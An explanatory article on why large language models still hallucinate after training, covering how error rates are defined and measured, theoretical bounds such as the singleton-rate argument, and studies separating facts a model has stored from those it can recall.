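# Residual hallucination in large language models: why broad training and testing do not remove factual errors

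## What is a hallucination, and how is its frequency counted?

Large language models are computer programs that learn from very large collections of text and then produce text. They run chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which people use to look up facts, summarise documents, write code and draft letters. Much of what the models write is correct, but some of it is false, and the false parts tend to read just like the true ones.

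*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. On 11 November 2025 the team, most of whom worked at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, asked three chatbots what PGGB stands for. ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth". Claude said the letters most commonly stand for the "Privately Held Global Growth and Income Fund", which it described as a fund trading on the New York Stock Exchange, although the initials of that name do not spell PGGB. DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot, answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three answers are wrong. The letters stand for the Production Guild of Great Britain. A chatbot that lacked this fact could still have written "I don't know" or asked where the user had come across the term, but none of the three did.

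Answers like these are hallucinations. A language model hallucinates when it produces a plausible, confidently stated falsehood or a claim that its cited source does not support. OpenAI's public explainer, *Why language models hallucinate*, defines hallucinations more briefly as "plausible but false statements". Plausibility matters because readers are unlikely to believe gibberish. The definition also requires confidence because wording such as "my guess is 1912, but check" warns the reader that the answer may be wrong. ChatGPT hedged at the start of its PGGB answer by saying that the letters can mean different things in different contexts, but this did not indicate that the meaning it then offered might not exist. The definition does not depend on intention, so one can count hallucinations without deciding whether a program can lie.

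### What the false statement contradicts

Suppose a doctor asks a chatbot to summarize a clinic letter that gives a dose of 5 mg, and the summary gives 50 mg. The summary contradicts the supplied text, so anyone with the letter can see the mistake. If the doctor instead asks for the drug's usual dose without supplying a letter and gets a wrong figure, the answer contradicts facts about the world, and someone would have to check a reference book to catch the mistake.

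Developers measure these failures separately. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which reports the company's pre-release tests, uses "input hallucination" for misreporting files, the output of software tools or the user's earlier messages, and "factual hallucinations" for false answers to questions that the model must answer from memory. Mythos 5.1 misreported its inputs significantly less than earlier Claude models but gave more wrong answers from memory than its predecessor, partly because it declined fewer questions.

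A claim is grounded if the source it cites, or the text the model had to work from, supports it. Grounding is different from truth. If the clinic letter contains the wrong dose, a faithful summary repeats the error, and the claim is grounded but false. If the summary adds a real side effect that the letter never mentions, that claim is true but ungrounded.

Some researchers therefore prefer a narrower definition, which counts only output that departs from the model's input or training data. Under this definition, a model that repeats a popular myth from its training data has not hallucinated, because the error came from the data. This helps engineers find the cause of an error, but it does little for people who act on the answer. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a test of factual knowledge, instead checks answers against authoritative publications.

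Citations fail in two ways that call for different checks. A model can invent a source. In November 2022 Meta released Galactica, a model for scientific writing. When a user asked it to draft a paper about creating avatars, it cited a paper that did not exist and attributed it to a real researcher in the field. Searching for the title quickly exposes this kind of error. A model can also cite a real source but misreport its contents, for example by reversing the outcome of a court decision. A title search will not catch that error, so someone has to read the source.

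The word "hallucination" has critics. In medicine, a hallucination is a false perception, but a language model writing text perceives nothing. Some researchers prefer "confabulation", which means filling a gap in memory with invented details, without intending to deceive. Hicks, Humphries and Slater argued in *Ethics and Information Technology* in 2024 that "bullshit" fits better, in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of speech made without concern for the truth. On their view, even a model's true statements are true only by accident. The computer scientist Mary Shaw objects that "hallucination" makes plain errors look like charming quirks of the software. These complaints are fair, but "hallucination" remains the common term, and the choice of word doesn't change how the errors are counted.

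### From training to release

The first stage of building a model is pretraining. A developer gathers a very large corpus, filters it and removes duplicates; for the Claude 5.1 models, Anthropic lists public web pages, public and private datasets, and text that other models generated. The developer then adjusts the model, over and over, so that it gets better at predicting the next piece of text from everything before it. These pieces, called tokens, are words or parts of words. The model gives a sequence of tokens w₁ to wₙ the probability

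p(w₁ … wₙ) = p(w₁) × p(w₂ | w₁) × … × p(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁),

where each factor is the probability of one token given all the earlier ones. To write, the model chooses one token at a time using these probabilities. The procedure rewards text that resembles the corpus, and no step in it compares a finished sentence with the facts.

Post-training turns the pretrained model into an assistant. Developers show it examples of good answers, collect ratings from people or from other models, and set tasks that a program can score. Much of this is reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earned a high score. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes using it to train models to work through a problem at length before they answer. Post-training is also the main opportunity to teach abstention, which means declining to answer, for example by saying "I don't know".

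Developers test saved snapshots of a model during training, and most of the figures they publish describe the final snapshot. Anthropic ran most of its tests on the 5.1 models itself and brought in outside testers for some of the rest. If a test reveals a fault, the developer can train the model further or add a safeguard around it. Residual hallucination is the hallucination that remains after training, testing and any such fixes, when the company decides to release the model.

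A released model may work with or without retrieval, which means fetching documents from the web or a private collection for the model to read before it answers. When GPT-5 came out, ChatGPT had web browsing on by default, but many requests from outside software to the same models did not use it, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). So two people could ask the same model the same question and get one answer drawn from web pages and another from memory.

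Calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its results, also matters throughout. Kalai and colleagues explain it with a weather forecaster, who is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days given a 70% chance of rain, and the same holds for every other percentage. Calibration alone does not keep false statements from readers. A model that answered every question wrongly, with 0% confidence in each answer, would be perfectly calibrated. The confidence figure is useful only when something acts on it, such as software that withholds every answer below a set confidence level.

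### Four rates and one example

To count hallucinations on short questions, a grader (a person or another model) first sorts the answers. One question that Jackson and colleagues use to illustrate their grading asks for the heating value of a type of coal coke, in million British thermal units per short ton, to one decimal place. The answer "24.8" is correct. "25" is partially correct, since it is accurate but not detailed enough. "28.0" is incorrect, and a reply that the model is not certain without checking a source counts as not attempted. Write c, p, i and a for the number of answers in each of these groups, in that order. Then:

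- accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a)
- error rate = i / (c + p + i + a)
- guess rate = i / (p + i + a)

The error rate is the share of all questions that the model answers incorrectly. The guess rate is the share of incorrect answers among the questions the model did not get right, which also include those it answered partially or not at all. Artificial Analysis, the testing firm where Jackson and colleagues work, calls the guess rate the "hallucination rate" and still uses that name in *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current version of its test.

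Now give two imaginary models the same 100 questions, with no partial answers.

| | Model A | Model B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right | 60 | 50 |
| Wrong | 24 | 5 |
| Abstained | 16 | 45 |
| Accuracy | 60% | 50% |
| Error rate | 24% | 5% |
| Guess rate | 24/40 = 60% | 5/50 = 10% |

Model A has higher accuracy, but Model B does better on the other two measures. Accuracy favors A because it treats an abstention exactly like a wrong answer. A gives ten more right answers than B and nineteen more wrong ones, so the better choice depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong one loses L points, A scores 60 − 24L and B scores 50 − 5L, so A scores higher only when L is below 10/19, or about half a point. A penalty that low may well be reasonable for someone collecting ideas for a pub quiz, but it is hard to imagine it being reasonable for drug doses.

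A's guess rate is 60%, but 29% of the answers it gave were wrong (24 of 84). For B, the share was 9% (5 of 55). This rate divides wrong answers by questions answered, and it is probably the most relevant one for a reader who already has an answer. *KGHaluBench* (2026), a test built on a database of linked facts, uses it for one of its two hallucination rates.

The guess rate can also make a strong model look bad. A model with 95 right answers, 4 wrong ones and 1 abstention has a guess rate of 80% but an error rate of 4%. A model that always abstains scores zero on both rates but is useless. Subtracting wrong answers from right ones does not fully solve this. Jackson and colleagues note that a model refusing every question would have placed fourth among the 36 they tested, because so few of the others scored above zero. A rate therefore needs to be reported with the accuracy or the number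 of abstentions.

Longer answers need different measures, because one answer can contain a dozen claims, some true and some false. The claim error rate is the share of all checked claims that are false. The response error rate is the share of answers with at least one false claim, and it rises with length. If each claim has a 5% chance of being false, independently of the others, an answer with ten claims has about a 40% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰) of containing at least one false claim. In practice errors cluster, so the true rate is usually lower than this calculation gives.

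The measured rate also depends on which errors count. In OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart from the GPT-5 release in 2025, 12.7% of the older model o3's claims contained errors, including minor ones, and 22.0% of its responses contained a major error. By the release of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, OpenAI was reporting the share of responses with any error, measured on conversations that users had flagged as containing mistakes. Comparing those two response rates therefore does not show whether the models improved.

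According to *Survey and analysis of hallucinations in large language models* (2025), no widely accepted metric captures every kind of hallucination. The labels for these metrics are also used inconsistently. In one passage, the GPT-5 system card uses "hallucination rate" to mean the share of claims that are false. A few paragraphs later, it uses the same term for the share of questions answered wrongly on a test of short factual questions. News reports give even less detail. The headline of Gülen (2025), *Study finds ChatGPT-5 has 25% error rate*, doesn't specify whether the 25% refers to questions, attempted answers or claims.

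*Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index*, a news article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, defines the hallucination rate as incorrect answers divided by total answers. It then gives Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview an accuracy of 54% and a hallucination rate of 88%. These cannot both be shares of the same total, because they add up to 142%. The 88% is a guess rate, which applies only to the 46% of questions that the model did not get right. The model therefore answered about 40% of all questions incorrectly (0.88 × 0.46), less than half the rate that the article's definition implies.

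## Why does a vast training corpus still leave false statements?

In May 2025, researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of one of their group, the computer scientist Adam Kalai, and told it to reply only if it knew the date. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. All three were wrong, as his birthday is in the autumn. OpenAI published the exchange that September in a preprint on the causes of such errors.

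Mistakes in the training text would explain some false statements, but a model trained only on true sentences would still produce others. Kalai and Vempala proved this for a simplified setting in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023). Kalai and colleagues extended the proof to questions and abstentions in a 2026 *Nature* article. Their proof relates writing to judging whether a given statement is true, which looks like an easier task.

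### From writing to judging

The proof divides a finite set of plausible texts, which excludes gibberish, into valid texts V and errors E. Let p(x) be the probability of text x in the source from which the developer samples the corpus. The proof assumes that this source contains no errors, so p(E) = 0. Let p̂(x) be the probability that the pretrained model gives to x. The model's error rate, err = p̂(E), is the total probability that it gives to errors.

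The model's probabilities can also serve as a judge:

1. Build a test in which half the texts come from p, and are therefore valid. The other half come from E, with every error equally likely.
2. Label a text "valid" if p̂(x) is greater than 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors. Otherwise label it "error".
3. Call the share of wrong labels err_iiv, short for "is it valid".

The theorem connects the two rates:

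err ≥ 2·err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ.

Here δ = |p̂(T) − p(T)|, where T is the set of texts above the threshold. Thus δ is the gap between the probability the model gives those texts and their real share of the source.

A label is wrong if an error is above the threshold or a valid text is below it. Each error above the threshold makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the model generates it with a probability greater than 1/|E|, so it adds at least twice as much to err as to err_iiv. B is the set of all texts below the threshold. The valid texts in B make up p(B)/2 of the test, so they contribute p(B) to 2·err_iiv. The model generates texts from B with a probability of at least p(B) − δ. B contains at most |V| valid texts, and the model gives each of them a probability of at most 1/|E|, so it generates errors from B with a probability of at least p(B) − δ − |V|/|E|. Adding the two cases gives the theorem.

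Suppose the source consists of the birthdays of 1,000 people, each mentioned equally often. With 365 possible dates per person, there are 1,000 valid statements and 364,000 errors. A model that has learned 500 of the birthdays gives each of those true statements a probability of 1/1,000. It spreads the other half of its probability evenly over all the dates for the remaining 500 people, which gives each date a probability of 1/365,000. This is just below the threshold of 1/364,000, so the judge labels every statement about those people "error". It is wrong about their 500 true birthdays, which make up a quarter of the test. With err_iiv = 0.25 and δ = 0, the theorem gives an error rate of at least 0.5 − 1/364, or 49.7%. The model's actual error rate is 49.9%.

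### Why next-word training keeps δ small

The model in this example could avoid every error by stating only the 500 birthdays it has learned. It would give those statements a total probability of 1, although they make up half of the source, so δ would be 0.5 and the bound would vanish. The theorem therefore permits a model without errors, as long as it is badly calibrated.

Pretraining discourages this. The usual objective is to minimize the cross-entropy loss, the average of −log p̂(x) over texts from the source. A model that gives zero probability to half of the true birthdays has an infinite loss. In milder cases the loss is finite, but training can still lower it. If we multiply the probability of every text in T by a factor s, then rescale so that all the probabilities add up to 1, the slope of the loss at s = 1 is p̂(T) − p(T), whose size is δ. If the model gives T a probability of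 80% when the real share is 50%, the slope is 0.3, and a slightly smaller s lowers the loss. A model flexible enough to make this kind of adjustment must therefore have δ = 0 at a minimum of the loss.

A small δ is easy to achieve. A model that gives every text the same probability has learned nothing, but its δ is zero. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) notes more generally that when all statements are in one group, even a constant function counts as calibrated, and that the requirement gets stricter as the groups get finer. The theorem requires calibration at only one threshold, so its conclusion is hard for a pretrained model to avoid.

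Some evidence suggests that pretrained models are calibrated. In OpenAI's 2023 measurements, GPT-4 was well calibrated on a multiple-choice exam after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning. Kalai and Vempala caution that choosing among four options differs from writing freely. Still, the drop in calibration fits their account, in which post-training lowers the hallucination rate partly by reducing calibration. In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025), Miao and Kearns deliberately reduced calibration by shifting probability toward well-learned facts, and hallucination fell.

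### What one-off facts reveal about missing ones

The theorem is useful only with an estimate of err_iiv. For facts without a pattern, such as birthdays, that estimate depends on how often questions concern facts missing from the corpus. Missing facts can't be counted directly, but their share can be estimated with a method that Alan Turing devised and I. J. Good published in 1953.

If one example is removed at random from a sample of N, the chance that it has no match among the rest is the number of examples that appear exactly once, divided by N. This fraction is the singleton rate, sr. The removed example is equivalent to a fresh draw from the source, and a sample of N − 1 is almost the same as one of N, so the singleton rate estimates the chance that the next draw will be new. If 20 out of 100 birthday mentions concern people who appear only once, about 20% of further mentions should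 concern people who have not appeared at all.

The singleton rate is easy to miscalculate because its denominator is the number of mentions, not the number of people. Suppose a corpus has 1,000 birthday mentions, of which 800 concern 50 celebrities and 200 concern people who appear once each. The singleton rate is 20%, even though those 200 people make up 80% of everyone in the corpus. The model does not necessarily get these one-off facts wrong. The proof uses them as a proxy for the facts that the corpus lacks.

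In the setting that Kalai and colleagues analyse, every question has one correct answer, chosen at random and independently of all the others, so that one person's birthday gives no clue to another's. "I don't know" also counts as valid. Because the training data hold no trace of the missing answers, it makes no difference to the mathematics if nature picks those answers after training has ended. Whatever labels the judge has assigned by then, on this part of the test they will be right half the time on average. Doubling err_iiv therefore gives back the whole share of missing facts, which sr estimates. With a probability of at least 99%,

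err ≥ sr − 2/min|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

where min|E| is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. The 2 is there because each question has two valid responses, the correct answer and the abstention. The term with N allows for bad luck in the sample.

For birthdays there are 364 wrong dates, so 2/min|E| is about 0.005. With a singleton rate of 0.2, the bound works out as follows.

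| Training examples (N) | Sampling term | Lower bound on error rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 | 0.903 | none (the result is negative) |
| 1,000,000 | 0.118 | 0.077 − δ |
| 100,000,000 | 0.015 | 0.180 − δ |

At N = 10,000 the formula gives −0.71, which is uninformative because an error rate cannot be negative. It turns positive at about 330,000 examples. The values are negative for small corpora because of large constants that come from the method of proof, not because small corpora are safer. A model trained on 10,000 examples may well do worse than one trained on 100 million.

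The newer bound also covers facts that the original one could not. Kalai and Vempala's 2023 version subtracts 300 times the ratio of true facts to possible falsehoods. This amount is negligible for a sentence about who ate what for lunch, where and why, because the false variants are almost endless. A birthday has one true date and 364 false ones, so the amount is 300/364, or 0.82, which makes the bound useless.

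Kalai and colleagues also prove that the bound is close to the best possible. Their algorithm memorizes every answer in the training data. On other questions, it abstains as often as the source does and otherwise guesses at random. It is perfectly calibrated, and its error rate is at most sr − sr/(max|E| + 1) + 13/√N, where max|E| is the largest number of wrong answers to any question. With 100 million birthday examples, this limit is 20.1%. The best rate a calibrated model can guarantee therefore lies between about 18% and 20%.

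This algorithm also shows why adding examples of "I don't know" to the corpus is not enough. Suppose people in the training text answer nine in ten birthday questions and say "I don't know" to the rest. A calibrated model will reproduce that proportion even for people it has never read about, because nothing in the training objective links abstaining to what the model itself doesn't know. More abstentions in the text would lower the error rate, but the model would also give fewer correct answers.

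The 18% bound on birthday errors covers a pretrained model that has no documents to consult and faces the same mix of questions as its corpus, so a chatbot's error rate may be different. A user who asks mostly about obscure people would probably see more errors, and one who asks about Einstein would see hardly any. The 18% bound also doesn't apply to country capitals, which appear many times in any large corpus. Their singleton rate is close to zero, and models rarely get them wrong.

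### More text brings more one-off facts

Even a corpus that covers much of the web mentions some facts only once. Kalai and Vempala give two reasons. Developers remove duplicate documents, which can leave a single mention of a fact that had been repeated. The frequencies of names and events also often follow power laws, where a few items appear constantly and many others rarely appear. In such data, a roughly constant share of the distinct items appears exactly once, however large the sample gets. New pages repeat Einstein's birthday, but they also include obituaries and town meeting notes about people whom no earlier page mentioned.

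A larger corpus helps a little. Suppose, for illustration, that the number of distinct facts grows as the 0.8th power of the amount of text. Ten times as much text then contains 6.3 times as many distinct facts, and 6.3 times as many one-off facts. The singleton rate is the number of one-off facts divided by the number of all mentions, so it falls from 20% to 12.6%, which lowers the floor by about a third. In practice the gain may be smaller, because the original text probably already contained the most widely repeated facts.

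This applies only to arbitrary facts, which a model must read to learn. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* gives the example that *The Shining* came out in 1977. No rule determines that date, so a model can learn it only by repetition. Spelling and arithmetic follow rules, which a model can learn from a limited number of examples. A model may never have read that 572 is less than 120,523, but it can work this out from how numbers are written. Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason for pretrained models to get such facts wrong, so these errors must have another cause.

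### Errors that the singleton rate does not explain

Some models make errors because their design doesn't suit the task. The theorem about judging also applies here: if even the best judge that a type of model can provide mislabels many texts, every model of that type must write many errors. Kalai and colleagues illustrate this with trigram models, which dominated the field in the 1980s and 1990s and predicted each word from the previous two. The openings "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of" end in the same two words, so a trigram model must give "her mind" and "his mind" the same probabilities in both sentences. If the two openings are equally common and these are the only endings, the model will be wrong half the time, no matter how much text it was trained on.

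Modern models have a similar weakness in counting letters. In ten separate trials reported in OpenAI's preprint, DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" when asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK. Meta AI and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better, and some of their answers were as high as 7. The models receive the word as tokens such as D, EEP, SEE and K, which hide most of the individual letters. DeepSeek-R1, a sister model trained to reason step by step, spelled the word out and correctly found one D. If the two DeepSeek models had similar training data, as the preprint assumes, DeepSeek-V3's errors came from the lack of a suitable method rather than a gap in its knowledge.

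Invented references to books and articles became one of the best-known failures of chatbots, but they are harder to explain. The singleton bound gives almost no reason to expect them, because few publications should appear only once in a large corpus. Authors list their publications on web pages and CVs, other authors cite them, and several indexes record them. Kalai submitted a dissertation at Carnegie Mellon in 2001. When Kalai's team asked three models without web search for its title, all three made one up. GPT-4o dated it to 2002, DeepSeek placed it at Harvard in 2005, and Llama placed it at MIT in 2007.

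Kalai and Vempala, who raised this puzzle too, suggested that a model may lack the capacity to store every title, because its parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) also have to encode everything else it learns. The *Nature* article describes the problem as poor representation and notes that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database filled from the same text. Both explanations are plausible, but neither article tests them. If they are right, looking up a reference should help even when everything in the database was also in the training corpus.

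The singleton proof also assumes a perfect corpus, an unchanging world and familiar questions. Each of these assumptions fails in practice, and each failure can add errors:

- Large corpora contain conspiracy theories, popular misconceptions and plain mistakes, and models repeat some of them. Post-training has reduced the most common ones.
- Facts change after the training cut-off. A model may correctly reproduce its corpus and still name a chief executive who has since resigned.
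- Users ask questions unlike anything in the training text. OpenAI's preprint gives the example of asking whether a pound of feathers or a pound of lead is heavier, which certain models may get wrong. Kalai and Vempala imagine the prompt "The 15 Elves of San Salami are named...", which has no true continuation except to back out, something that written text rarely does.
- Some questions have an answer that no practical computation can find, such as the content of a well-encrypted message without the key. The right response is to abstain, however much text the model has read.

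### Theorems about inevitability

Several theorists have argued that no training method could remove hallucination. In *Hallucination is Inevitable*, Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) define truth as a function f that gives every possible question exactly one correct answer. They count a model as hallucinating if, however many examples of f it has been trained on, it still gets at least one question wrong.

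The proof uses diagonalization, a method that the mathematician Georg Cantor invented to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. Let h₀, h₁, h₂ and so on be all the models under consideration, at every stage of training, and let s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on be all possible questions. If f is chosen so that the correct answer to s₀ differs from h₀'s answer, the correct answer to s₁ differs from h₁'s, and so on, then every model is wrong about at least one question. If the correct answer to each sᵢ instead differs from the answers of all the models from h₀ to hᵢ, then every model is wrong infinitely often. For example, h₃ fails on s₃ and on every question after it.

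Xu and colleagues conclude that nobody can eliminate hallucination from real models, and their argument makes no assumptions about a model's design or the quality of its data. However, their proof defines the correct answers based on the models' answers. A program that gives these correct answers to every question does exist. The theorem rules out a single model that would be right whatever the truth turned out to be, but people who use a chatbot only need it to be right about the actual world.

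*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) applies the argument to all computable models at once and claims that the resulting f is also computable. These claims conflict, because if f were computable, a program for it would be on the list, and by construction f would have to differ from itself on one question. Xu and colleagues avoid this contradiction by proving the result for sets of models that a program can list, and separately for each individual model.

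The paper also states limits that later citations of the theorem tend to omit. The theorem does not apply to a model that gets information about f from outside its training examples, such as from a search engine, a database or a calculator, and many current chatbots have such tools. A model can also refuse any number of questions, but if it answers a question from outside its training data, it is possible to construct a world in which that answer is wrong. The theorem does not measure how often errors occur.

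*Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (Suzuki, He and colleagues, 2025) considers how often hallucinations occur. An infinite set of questions can have a very small total probability. Suppose half of the questions users asked were one character long, a quarter two characters, an eighth three, and so on. There would be infinitely many possible questions longer than 20 characters, but only about one in a million questions asked would be that long. A model could fail on all of them and users would rarely see those errors.

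Suzuki and colleagues prove that some training method can make the probability of hallucination as low as one likes, whatever the truth is and whatever questions users ask. The training questions must come from the same distribution as the users' questions, every training answer must be acceptable, and there must be enough examples. The method in the proof memorizes the answers to short questions and returns an empty reply to anything else, so it needs enough examples for nearly every short question to appear in training. With 26 letters and a space, there are about 4 × 10²⁸ possible strings of 20 characters, so no one could carry this out, and Suzuki and colleagues do not propose it as a practical method. They also show that no method can do much better without assumptions about how language works.

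Their theorem is compatible with the singleton bound because the two concern samples of different sizes. If the distribution of questions never changes, a growing sample eventually covers almost all of it, the singleton rate goes to zero, and the bound disappears. Kalai and Vempala's argument concerns the corpora that developers actually have, which are far from that point.

### The trade-off between breadth and validity

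Another group of theorems concerns whether a model can avoid falsehoods while still being able to state every truth. In *On the Limits of Language Generation*, Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024) treat the set of true statements as an unknown "language" K from a known list of candidates. The model receives more and more examples from K and must produce new ones. Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan had already shown that, for any countable list of candidates, some algorithm eventually produces only valid new statements. However, their algorithm achieved this by producing a narrower range of the true statements as it received more examples.

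Kalavasis and colleagues prove that this loss is unavoidable for most interesting lists of candidates, at least for models that write one token at a time. Later work extended the result to other kinds of generator. A small example shows where the difficulty comes from. All possible statements are numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on, either all of them are true or exactly one is false, and the model sees only true examples. The model can never rule out that a statement it has not yet seen is false. A cautious model could always withhold the lowest-numbered statement it has not seen. It would eventually withhold the false statement permanently if there is one, but otherwise it would always be withholding a true one.

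In this example, a cautious model gives up only one statement at a time. In general it can lose more, though Kalavasis and colleagues report a later algorithm by Kleinberg and Wei that eventually stops hallucinating and still covers a substantial part of the language. For every combination of breadth and hallucination rate, *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) gives a list of candidates that allows that combination and nothing stricter. It is not yet known when a model can gain breadth by accepting more hallucination.

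The trade-off also depends on the model seeing only true statements. Kalavasis and colleagues show that if the model also sees false statements labelled as false, it can achieve both validity and full breadth for any countable list. In the example, the model can assume that everything is true until someone shows it the false statement. They see this as a theoretical reason for post-training, where human ratings can supply such labels. But the guarantee holds only as the number of examples grows without limit, and no one can label every falsehood. However, a useful product does not need to be able to state every truth. A medical chatbot that leaves out some true sentences about a drug may be acceptable if the sentences it does write are correct.

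### Abstaining as a way out

OpenAI's preprint gives a simple counterexample to the claim that hallucination is inevitable. A system made of a question-and-answer database and a calculator could answer questions such as "What is the chemical symbol for gold?" and "3 + 8", and reply "I don't know" to everything else. It would never hallucinate, but it would be badly calibrated as a model of language, as the theorem about judging requires. According to OpenAI's public explainer, accuracy will never reach 100% because some real questions have no available answer, but a model can still avoid hallucinating by abstaining when it is uncertain.

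The counterexample shows that hallucination is not strictly inevitable, but few people would pay for that system. The harder task is to get a broad model to abstain on the right questions. The earlier example with 1,000 birthdays suggests that this may be possible. When asked about one of the 500 people whose birthdays it has learned, the model gives the correct date a probability of 1. For anyone else, it gives each date a probability of 1/365. A rule that withholds every answer with a probability below 50% would remove all the errors and keep every birthday the model had learned, and the model would answer half of the questions. Real models rarely separate what they have learned from what they are guessing this cleanly.

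## Which facts do models get wrong, and what happens inside them?

Real models can learn a fact and still fail to produce it when asked, a possibility the birthday example leaves out. Early researchers mostly attributed errors to missing knowledge, because models did worst on facts that their training text rarely mentioned. Experiments on newer models suggest that failed recall causes more of the errors than those researchers thought.

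### How often the training text mentions a fact

The developers of BLOOM and GPT-Neo, two older families of language models, published their training text, so outsiders could count how often it covered a given fact. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, did this for two standard sets of factual questions. They treated a document as relevant if it mentioned both the subject of the question and the answer, such as Dante and Florence for "In what city was the poet Dante born?" The largest BLOOM model, with 176 billion parameters, correctly answered about 25% of questions with around ten relevant documents and more than 55% of those with 10,000. These counts are rough, because only a third of the 300 matched documents the team read contained enough information to answer the question.

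People who had the background text in front of them did best on questions about rare facts, which suggests that those questions aren't inherently harder. A second experiment gives better evidence that repetition itself matters. The team trained a smaller model twice, the second time without the documents relevant to a sample of questions. Accuracy fell a lot on questions that had originally had many relevant documents. It hardly changed on questions that had only had a few, because the first model had also done badly on those.

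Kandpal and colleagues doubted that larger models would solve the problem. On questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents, BLOOM's accuracy rose steadily with the logarithm of its size. If that trend continued, matching human accuracy would take a model with more than 10¹⁸ parameters, over five million times as many as the largest BLOOM. They did not expect more text to help much either, because facts that were rare in one of the five corpora they compared tended to be rare in the others, with rank correlations between 0.87 and 0.97.

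Miao and Kearns tested the singleton bound, which concerns facts that appear only once, by controlling how often each fact was repeated. In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, they first used a very simple model that predicts each item in a film record (actor, co-star, title, director, genre, year) from the item before it. As the singleton rate rose from 0% to 100%, the share of generated records that were false rose from about 0% to about 50%. This share rose only about half as much as the singleton rate, which is compatible with the bound because the bound subtracts miscalibration, and miscalibration also rose.

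They then fine-tuned two older language models, T5 and GPT-2, on invented biographies. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further, usually on a much smaller set of examples. Lower singleton rates again went with less hallucination. In one run with a singleton rate of about 28%, they repeated 5% of the training examples ten times in the last stage of training, and the smallest T5 model's hallucination rate fell by about 40%. Its accuracy on direct questions held steady, but would have kept improving slowly without the repetition. In GPT-2, whose design is closer to that of current chatbots, repetition at the end made hallucination worse, and repetition at the start reduced it by only 8–10%. These models are very small, and the difference between T5 and GPT-2 is a good reason not to expect a 40% reduction in a large chatbot.

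### What scale improved

Developers of the strongest models keep their training text secret, so outsiders cannot repeat Kandpal's count on them. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) instead inferred which facts the models had stored from their answers. They tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, sampling eight responses to each question.

To test storage, they gave the model the page's text up to the point where the answer appears, typically about 100 words, and asked it to continue the sentence or to answer a question about what came next. They counted a fact as stored if the model was right more than half the time on either task. To test recall, they removed the page and asked four questions. Two followed the direction of the original text, such as where the band Oasis played its first gig, and two reversed it, such as which band first played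 at the Boardwalk club. They counted a fact as recalled only if the model was right more than half the time on each question.

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95–98% of the facts. They failed to recall 26–34% of the facts when they answered immediately and 11–12% when they could reason first. Popular and obscure facts differed mostly in recall, as the results for Gemini 3 Pro show.

| Gemini 3 Pro | Least-visited fifth of pages | Most-visited fifth of pages |
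| --- | --- | --- |
| Facts stored | 94.5% | 99.5% |
| Stored facts recalled without reasoning | 63.3% | 84.6% |
| Stored facts recalled with reasoning | 83.4% | 95.9% |

In Google's Gemma 3 models, the share of facts that the model had not stored fell from 85% at 1 billion parameters to 23% at 27 billion. The share that it had stored but could not recall grew, reaching 40% when the model answered without reasoning. Larger models gave more correct answers overall, but they could not recall many of the additional facts they had stored.

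The definitions exaggerate this gap somewhat, because a fact counts as stored if the model succeeds at one of two tasks, but as recalled only if it answers all four questions correctly. A model with an independent 92% chance of passing each question would pass all four only 72% of the time. Some gap remains even when only questions in the original direction are counted, where GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of the facts it had stored. Fewer than 5% of all responses were partial answers or abstentions, so most of the failures were wrong answers. The prompts asked for only the answer, which may have discouraged the models from abstaining.

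The 95% figure also applies only to Wikipedia, which developers are especially likely to include in training and which other websites copy and paraphrase. The figure would probably be much lower for facts found on only one obscure web page, the kind counted in the singleton rate. For Wikipedia facts, however, Kandpal's extrapolation now seems to greatly underestimate what models can store.

In models trained to reason, reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts that the model had stored but not recalled directly, and only 5–20% of those it had not stored. None of the questions needed several steps of logic, so Calderon and colleagues conclude that reasoning mostly helps a model recall facts it has already stored. This fits Kalai's suggestion that a network may store a book title less reliably than a database does, although the test did not cover invented references.

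### Why a stored fact can be out of reach

Finding out why recall fails requires control over all of a model's training data. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) therefore invented 100,000 people, gave each a birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and work city, and wrote their biographies from templates. They trained small models from scratch on all the biographies, then fine-tuned them on questions and answers about half the people. They then tested whether the models could answer the same questions about the other half, who had appeared in the biographies but not in the fine-tuning questions.

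When trained on one biography per person, always in the same sentence order, the model reproduced the biographies almost perfectly but answered only 9.7% of the questions correctly. Neither a larger model nor more than a thousand passes through the text fixed this. Training on five biographies per person, each worded differently and with its sentences shuffled, raised accuracy to 96.6%. Accuracy was only 41% when the five biographies differed in wording but kept the same sentence order.

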